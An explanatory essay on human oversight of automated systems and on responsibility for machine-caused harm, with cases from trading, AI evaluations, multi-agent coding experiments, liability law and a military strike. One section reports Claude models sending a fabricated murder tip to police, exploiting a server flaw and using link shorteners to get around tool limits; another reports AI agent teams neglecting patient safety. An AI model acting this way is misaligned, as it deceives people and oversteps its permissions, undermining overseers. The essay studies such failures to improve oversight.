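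Guarantees also have to last after people can no longer strike. A later government could repeal a tax on AI or ignore a court order to pay. Governments have held back from this partly because police, soldiers and clerks may refuse to carry out the government's orders. Machines in these jobs might obey anyone with the authority or the passwords to instruct them. A country could keep this safeguard by reserving certain posts for people even where machines were cheaper, but its armed forces might then be slower than those of a rival without this rule.

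## What can a human supervisor see and stop when machines act on machines?

Having a person supervise machines is a safeguard only if that person can tell what the machines are doing and stop them in time. Someone running a lathe has this operating control because they can see the cut and reach the switch. Control is harder when machines respond to one another, as when programs trade shares or AI agents work in teams. The machines may act too fast for anyone to react or take too many actions for anyone to check, and the supervisor may not understand what is going wrong. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

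### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC, which regulates futures trading, and the SEC, which regulates share trading, investigated together. Their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* centre on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-Minis to protect themselves against falling prices. Worries about European debt had already made it a bad day for the market, and buyers were scarce.

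| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb many of the sales |
| 2:41–2:44 | These firms sell what they have bought. Trading volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster, and the price falls about 3% |
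| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies, then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

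WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to own any. The rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000.

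The fund had apparently sold this many E-Minis only once before. People handled part of that sale, which took five hours, according to *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*, a post on the blog Practical Stock Investing. This time the program took about 20 minutes. The manager could have set a minimum price, or set the program to check back after selling a certain amount, but did neither.

The five-second pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which halts trading when waiting orders would move the price too far at once. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, but the safeguard didn't require anyone to. According to the staff report, a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. The price had been falling faster and faster until the pause, and selling eased immediately afterwards, though the price might have recovered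 anyway.

Other automatic rules worked less well that afternoon. Many firms' systems stopped trading individual shares when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm but removed buyers from the market at once. Some sellers then found only stub quotes, absurd prices that dealers posted because the rules required them to post something. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a penny a share. A nationwide trading halt, designed after the 1987 crash, did not operate because it required a fall of at least 10%.

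Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these pauses made it hard for traders to value funds that held the paused shares.

Understanding the crash took far longer than stopping it. The regulators published their explanation almost five months later, and it was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

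### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American firm that carried out share orders for other brokers, had no automatic pause to protect it on 1 August 2012. The program that sent its orders to the exchanges still contained an obsolete function. The SEC found that Knight installed new code incorrectly, which activated the old function. That function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

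By the time Knight stopped it, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, according to the SEC's order. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had people on duty, but Investment Executive reports that the firm failed to act on automated emails that the fault generated before the market opened. Once trading began, the technicians looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. They had missed one of eight servers when they installed the new code, but they suspected the code itself and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. The old function then started running on those too.

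The firm also had a risk-monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not connected to the order system, so orders did not stop when Knight passed its own preset limits. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic limit of $300 million would have stopped the program after about two minutes, even if no one knew about the old function or the eighth server.

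People can therefore control machines that act much faster than they do by deciding in advance when the machines must stop. They have to foresee the kind of harm, such as a sudden fall in price or an excessive position, but not necessarily its cause. They also need something to measure. A simple limit can cap the dollar value of a shareholding, but it can't catch a false statement on a web form, because the statement has no number attached.

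### A hundred flags an hour

Where a simple limit won't work, organisations often use software to flag suspicious actions for people to review. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions an hour, software flags 1% of them, and each review takes three minutes. Each hour's 100 flagged actions would take 300 minutes to review, so five reviewers would have to work without pause. Covering every hour of the week would take 21 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays or illness.

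Five reviewers would also have no spare time to clear a backlog after a busy hour. If 200 actions were already waiting, a new one would wait two hours, more than twice as long as Knight took to lose $460 million.

Suppose that the software flags 80% of errors and the reviewers recognise 90% of those. Together they catch 72% of errors (0.8 × 0.9). If 50 of the 10,000 actions are errors, the software flags 40, the reviewers catch 36, and 14 get through every hour. Ten of those 14 never reach a reviewer, so more careful reviewing wouldn't catch them. Flagging 5% of actions might find more of them, but it would take 25 reviewers, and they would spend more of their time on false alarms, which already make up 60 of the 100 flags.

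### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

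The website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No one at either organisation noticed until one machine had sent the tip and another had discarded it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

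The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model cannot complete its task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping as it should. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that it did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often its models do this.

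An earlier Anthropic investigation gives an idea of how many records there are to check. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, for cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from January. Staff found these transcripts only while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator.

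Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Human reviewers spending three minutes on each would have needed 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full-time for a year. The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but finding the four break-ins again was an easy test because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

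Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built a real-time safeguard much like the exchange's pause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. As described, this safeguard would not have stopped the police tip, because the model was supposed to be online and only filled in a form. Anthropic says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report when it tried them, but the next unintended action may be of a kind that nobody has tried them on.

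### What automation leaves to people

A reviewer who recognises 90% of errors may be hard to find. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising an automated process can be harder than running it by hand. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the process by hand lose the skill to do so, which they need most when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

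People are also bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator learns of the fault only when it is too large for the controller to correct. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

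Later experiments found that people also rely on a machine's advice when they have better evidence in front of them, a problem called automation bias. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

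Experienced people are better at catching a machine's mistakes, but they still miss many. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

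A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that training in AI does not remove the bias. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and they diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored 85%, while those who received deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%. In another 2025 experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels on images. People accepted more wrong labels if they had to correct the ones they rejected. Reviewers who must write a report every time they object might also accept more errors.

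Two recent studies provide evidence on Bainbridge's point about lost skill. A 2025 study looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found growths in 28% of them before they began using AI for some patients, and in 22% afterwards, though something else may also have changed between the two periods. In a randomised experiment from January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The difference was largest on questions about finding faults, a skill people need when they approve AI-written code.

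Reviewing flagged actions differs from taking advice because a flag gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious. But people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. If the reviewers in the earlier example recognised only half of the flagged errors, flagging and review together would catch 40% of all errors, down from 72%.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

Using AI to check AI, as Anthropic did, avoids human boredom and delay, but it does not guarantee that anyone checks the result as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the basic version of the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

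The researchers deliberately gave the program two goals it could not meet together, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient.

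Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A supervisor who tested a team on one job would therefore learn little about how it would behave on another.

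Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this in people in 1968 by having students overhear someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear too.

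The AI coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

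Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

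The experiment tested only Claude models, and it set goals that could not both be met, which real projects do not always do. Still, it suggests a practical step for human supervisors. They cannot read every message that a team of agents exchanges, but they can decide beforehand which agent will be required to test the final result and able to change it.

### Rules that require a human overseer

Many governments respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. The American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require of them, as research on automation bias suggests. Worse, the requirement can make a flawed system look legitimate. An agency can adopt software too unreliable to use alone and defend it by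 pointing to the official who checks its output. That official may then take the blame for the software's mistakes.

An imperfect check is better than none if the agency would use the software anyway. But if the agency approves the software only because of the check, the right comparison is with not using the software at all. A check that catches 72% of the errors the software introduces still lets through the other 28%. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

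The most prominent law of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, and interpret its output and override or ignore it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people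 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts.

Article 14 is weakest on speed. A stop button works only if somebody presses it in time, and Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop its program. The article requires oversight measures to suit a system's risks and degree of autonomy, which leaves room for automatic limits but does not explicitly require them. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits share trading and general web browsing by AI agents, so those uses alone would not make Knight's program or the model that sent the police tip high-risk. Separate EU rules do require firms that trade by algorithm to have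 automatic limits and a way to cancel all their orders at once.

The article does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. A company could give one well-trained person 100 flags an hour to review and argue that the law allowed it, though a regulator might object that such oversight was not effective.

The EU's rules focus mostly on whether supervisors understand the system, but some of their remedies are weak. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the computer had failed to report. Pairs of people working together made both kinds of mistake as often as individuals did. Because the EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, its rule may work better, but both people could still defer to the same computer.

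Regulators could make Article 14 much stronger by asking for evidence that people oversee machines "effectively". A company could slip known errors into the work that its overseers review and count how many they catch. Many airports already test luggage screeners this way, by adding images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags. The method replaces an assumed catch rate of 90% with a measured one, and it gives people who rarely see a real threat some practice at finding one.

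## Who is responsible when harm comes from a chain of machines?

Supervisors and automatic limits will not prevent every accident, and anyone who gets hurt will want to know who is responsible. Suppose a robot maker uses AI design software to produce a lighter bracket for a robot's arm. The software treats the load on the bracket as steady, although the arm will stop and start thousands of times a day, so it designs the bracket too thin. A supplier's automated plant builds the bracket exactly as designed. A warehouse buys the robot, and fourteen months later the bracket cracks and the arm falls on a worker, breaking her shoulder.

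People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person meets two conditions. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it might cause. The control condition is that they could have prevented the harm by acting differently. A nurse who gives a patient a drug that someone else mislabelled lacks knowledge, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. In the bracket case, knowledge, control and profit belong to different people.

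| Stage | Who could have known? | Who could have prevented the injury? | Who profited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The software's developers knew that it sometimes misjudged loads, but never saw this bracket. The robot maker's engineer saw the bracket, but it looked normal | The developers, by testing the software on moving parts; the engineer, by testing a sample bracket until it broke | The software company and the robot maker |
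| Manufacture | Plant staff could see that the bracket was thinner than older ones, but not that it was too thin | The plant's owner, by testing samples for strength | The plant's owner |
| Use | A technician might have heard the bracket creak | A supervisor, by stopping the robot | The warehouse's owner |

### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case where a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make such cases inevitable. He says the instructions for an ordinary product settle who is responsible, because the user learns from them what the product will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, since everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

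A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines lifts in a tall office building that learn by trial and error where people will want to be picked up. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The building's managers used the lifts correctly. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since they left the factory, and that nobody could have predicted this delay. More testing would not remove such errors, because the lifts learn by trying things that may not work.

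Matthias also describes how programmers have gradually lost control over their products. Programmers once wrote every line of a program and could correct any of them. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly. In genetic programming, software evolves other software, so machine-written code comes between the programmer and the result. The bracket case takes this loss of control further, because a machine-made design then goes to a machine-run plant.

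Matthias's argument needs something like the dependence premise. He accepts that society could avoid the gap by not using learning machines, but considers this unrealistic because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis require them. But companies still choose which of these machines to sell and where to use them. A lift company that knows its lifts will occasionally strand somebody has knowingly taken that risk. Matthias answers that statistics about how often lifts work well don't rule out errors, and so don't help to decide who is responsible for one. But people often blame others for harming victims whom nobody could have identified in advance. A drunk driver, for example, doesn't know whom he will hit. If knowing the kind of harm and its likelihood is enough to make someone responsible, the gap covers only harms that nobody had good reason to expect.

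### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials each contribute a little to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. Two versions of the bracket accident show how this problem differs from a responsibility gap.

In one version, the developers leave a warning about moving parts out of the user guide. The engineer skips a strength test to meet a deadline. A plant worker notices how thin the bracket is but assumes somebody approved it, and the technician puts off investigating a creak. An investigator who knew all the facts would find several people to blame, each for something small.

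In the other version, everyone is careful. The developers test the software on thousands of moving parts, and the engineer runs every standard test, but the bracket fails because of a weakness no expert knew to look for. An investigator who knew all the facts would find nobody to blame, so only this version is a responsibility gap.

A problem of many hands and a responsibility gap look alike to the injured worker, who hears in both cases that the software made a mistake. Companies therefore have a reason to describe the first as the second.

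Automation can also make the problem of many hands worse. Suppose that design review, factory inspection and maintenance each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if the factory's inspection machines only compare each part with its design, they will miss every design error, and one such error in a hundred will get through. If the maintenance checklist also comes from the faulty design software and omits the badly designed part, one in ten will. Each person may still believe that two other checks are in place.

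### Someone who understands the system and expects to answer for it

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two requirements for preventing responsibility gaps. They developed them for autonomous weapons but also apply them to other machines, such as self-driving cars.

The tracking requirement is that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from huskies scored well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The design software has a similar fault, because it would have produced the same bracket whether the arm stopped ten times a day or ten thousand.

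Under the tracing requirement, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the developers know their software misjudges moving parts but assume customers will check its designs. The engineer who approves the bracket knows she will have to answer for it but believes the software handles moving parts well. Nobody both knows about the flaw and expects to answer for it, so there is a responsibility gap even though everybody means well.

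This kind of gap has ordinary remedies, such as telling the engineer about the software's limits and training her to test for them. If her managers knew she lacked this training, they may be responsible for what followed, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink.

The requirement may ask too much of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the laws of war, the risk that an enemy will tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. A product made by several companies could be just as hard for one person to understand.

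Their best reply is that people can make the task easier by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The warehouse could fence off the robot so that nobody would need to predict when its arm might fall.

### Blaming the nearest person

Making one person responsible for a system can also make them a convenient scapegoat. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

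Her main example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out. Backup pipes did not help because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

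Newspapers blamed the operators. But the control room gave them no direct reading of an important water level, and a substitute gauge misled them. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that concentrating on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

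She also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that Uber had not designed its software to allow for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. They also criticised the company's safety culture.

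Anyone who thinks the idea lets operators off too easily can point to that phone. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber should have expected its drivers' attention to lapse, as Bainbridge's work on automation had suggested decades earlier. In the bracket case, a supervisor who had restarted the robot after a minor alarm would be easier to blame than the developers who decided not to test moving parts, because a security camera might show her pressing the button but there would be no film of their decision.

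### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap rests on a confusion. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that it does not exist, and John Danaher summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If investigators can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and a machine is not something people can sensibly blame, then there is nobody who ought to be responsible but isn't, just as nobody is to blame when a storm blows a tile off a sound roof.

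A defender of the gap can answer that a robot is not like a storm, because people chose to build it and made money from it. This explains why victims of a robot accident feel that somebody owes them something. But it is also a reason to look again at the people who made those choices, as the sceptics recommend.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility a "red herring". Research on the mind suggests that people often don't know why they act as they do and have limited control over it, yet they still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant are more concerned about unequal vulnerability. A careless engineer can feel ashamed when she meets the injured worker, and may change how she works, but the design software can't feel shame or lose anything.

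In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he took every care and it wasn't enough. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they did anything wrong.

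He then imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds it up when fog seems to clear, and whose owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Neither would cause a crash alone, but together they do. The software's designer and the owner both owe the victims an answer. Kiener rejects the idea that each additional responsible person reduces everyone else's responsibility. In the bracket case, the developers, the engineer, the plant's owner and the warehouse would all have to answer to the worker.

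The worker might get little from this if a hundred people each told her they had done their best. Kiener admits that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. His approach would still help her, because nobody could avoid her questions by blaming the software. Their answers, taken together, might also show whether everyone had been careful.

Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and thinks people should welcome some of them. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator. Either choice would wrong one of the patients, and making it could haunt a doctor for years, so there may be some benefit in leaving it to a machine. However, somebody would still have to decide which rule the machine follows.

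### Paying without being to blame

Blame is about who deserves criticism or punishment, while liability is about who has to pay. Matthias says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that manufacturers can be neither blamed nor held liable for what learning machines do. But the law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. Under strict liability, a company must compensate someone injured by its defective product even if it took every reasonable care.

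Suppose the robot maker sells 10,000 robots and five of them injure people, at an average cost of €200,000 per injury. Strict liability would add €1 million to the company's costs, or €100 a robot. If a strength test costs €30 a robot and prevents four of the five injuries, testing every robot costs €300,000 and saves €800,000. The company gains by testing, even if no court ever considers whether it was careless. If injured people had to bear their own losses, testing would still cost the company €300,000 but save it nothing.

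The European Union has had a form of strict liability for products since 1985, but it was unclear how far the law covered software. A new Product Liability Directive settles this. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, while older products remain under the old rules. Since a directive binds companies only through national law, victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for longer.

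The directive counts software as a product, whether it is sold on a disc or provided over the internet. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The directive also covers digital files that control machines such as lathes, mills and 3D printers. The injured worker could therefore claim against the robot maker, and perhaps also against a design firm if it had sold the file for the bracket. The plant's owner could escape liability by showing that the fault came from the robot maker's instructions. If several companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

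Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the fault probably did not exist when it supplied the product. It can no longer do so if the fault comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The robot maker would be liable if it sent out an update that moved the arm faster and overloaded the bracket. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after its sale, so the maker of Matthias's lifts could not avoid liability just by saying that the lifts had changed their own settings. But the executive could not claim under the directive, because it covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not a missed business deal.

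The injured worker must still prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the worker shows that her claim is likely to be true but the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

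The directive leaves part of the responsibility gap open by allowing manufacturers a defence. They don't have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. The defence is hard to establish, because it depends on what experts anywhere could have discovered, not on what the company knew. Countries may also remove it for certain products.

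In the United States, product liability comes mostly from state law. Manufacturers are generally strictly liable for a product that departs from its design. The bracket matched its design exactly, so in many states the worker would have to show that a safer design was practicable. That would be easy for a bracket, which could have been thicker, but much harder for a language model. Workers' compensation would normally pay her regardless of fault and prevent her from suing the warehouse if it employed her, though she could still sue the robot maker.

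American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed after a 14-year-old user's death, but the parties settled before trial. Juries can divide responsibility between a person and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a Miami jury found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

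### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that about 120 children were killed. According to Just Security, a preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and attributed the strike to an outdated target record. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

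According to most accounts, the intelligence was old. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says the United States had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

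The role of AI is less clear. The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Officials told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. According to 凤凰网, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, each side left the same check to the other, which is the kind of gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

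Other sources point to human error. Three people told CNN that officials had repeatedly ignored warnings in the Pentagon's software for preparing targets to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, officials knew that the intelligence needed checking, and those who dismissed the warnings are to blame. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) in March also thought that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. But officials might prefer to blame human error if they had promoted the technology, or Maven if they had ignored warnings.

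According to Anzalone's article *UN Report* (2026), published on an anti-war website, United Nations investigators rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the naval base had hit the school by accident. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is consistent with the reports about old intelligence, because an attacker can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. Ignorance would not necessarily be an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

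By late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. It also notes a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if Petraeus is right, the public does not know who approved the strike, what that person had seen, or how much time they had to check it. Without those facts, blaming whoever gave the final approval could make that person a moral crumple zone. The analyst's note, the unconnected databases and the ignored warnings all suggest a problem of many hands.

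Strict liability is unlikely to help the families of people killed in war. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had an advanced automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives of some of the victims sued the American government and the companies that had built the system. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over combat in wartime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility.

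### What a longer chain changes

The bracket's history could involve even fewer people. An AI system might have written the design software, and robots might have built the plant. Fewer people would then have had a chance to notice the thin bracket, and the worker would have fewer people to question. But somebody would still have decided to sell the robot, and a company would still have profited from it. They would have to answer for how well they had tested a product they did not fully understand.

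Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when machines build other machines, but people still bear it as long as they decide whether to use those machines. If everyone took proper care and nobody had reason to expect the harm, nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents that involve no AI. The law can still make the seller pay. Much more often, someone could have known about the danger, but this is hard to prove afterwards. Companies and armies could make proof easier by recording who approved each design or target, what evidence they saw and which warnings they overrode. They would have to keep these records before anything went wrong, and let outsiders see them afterwards.
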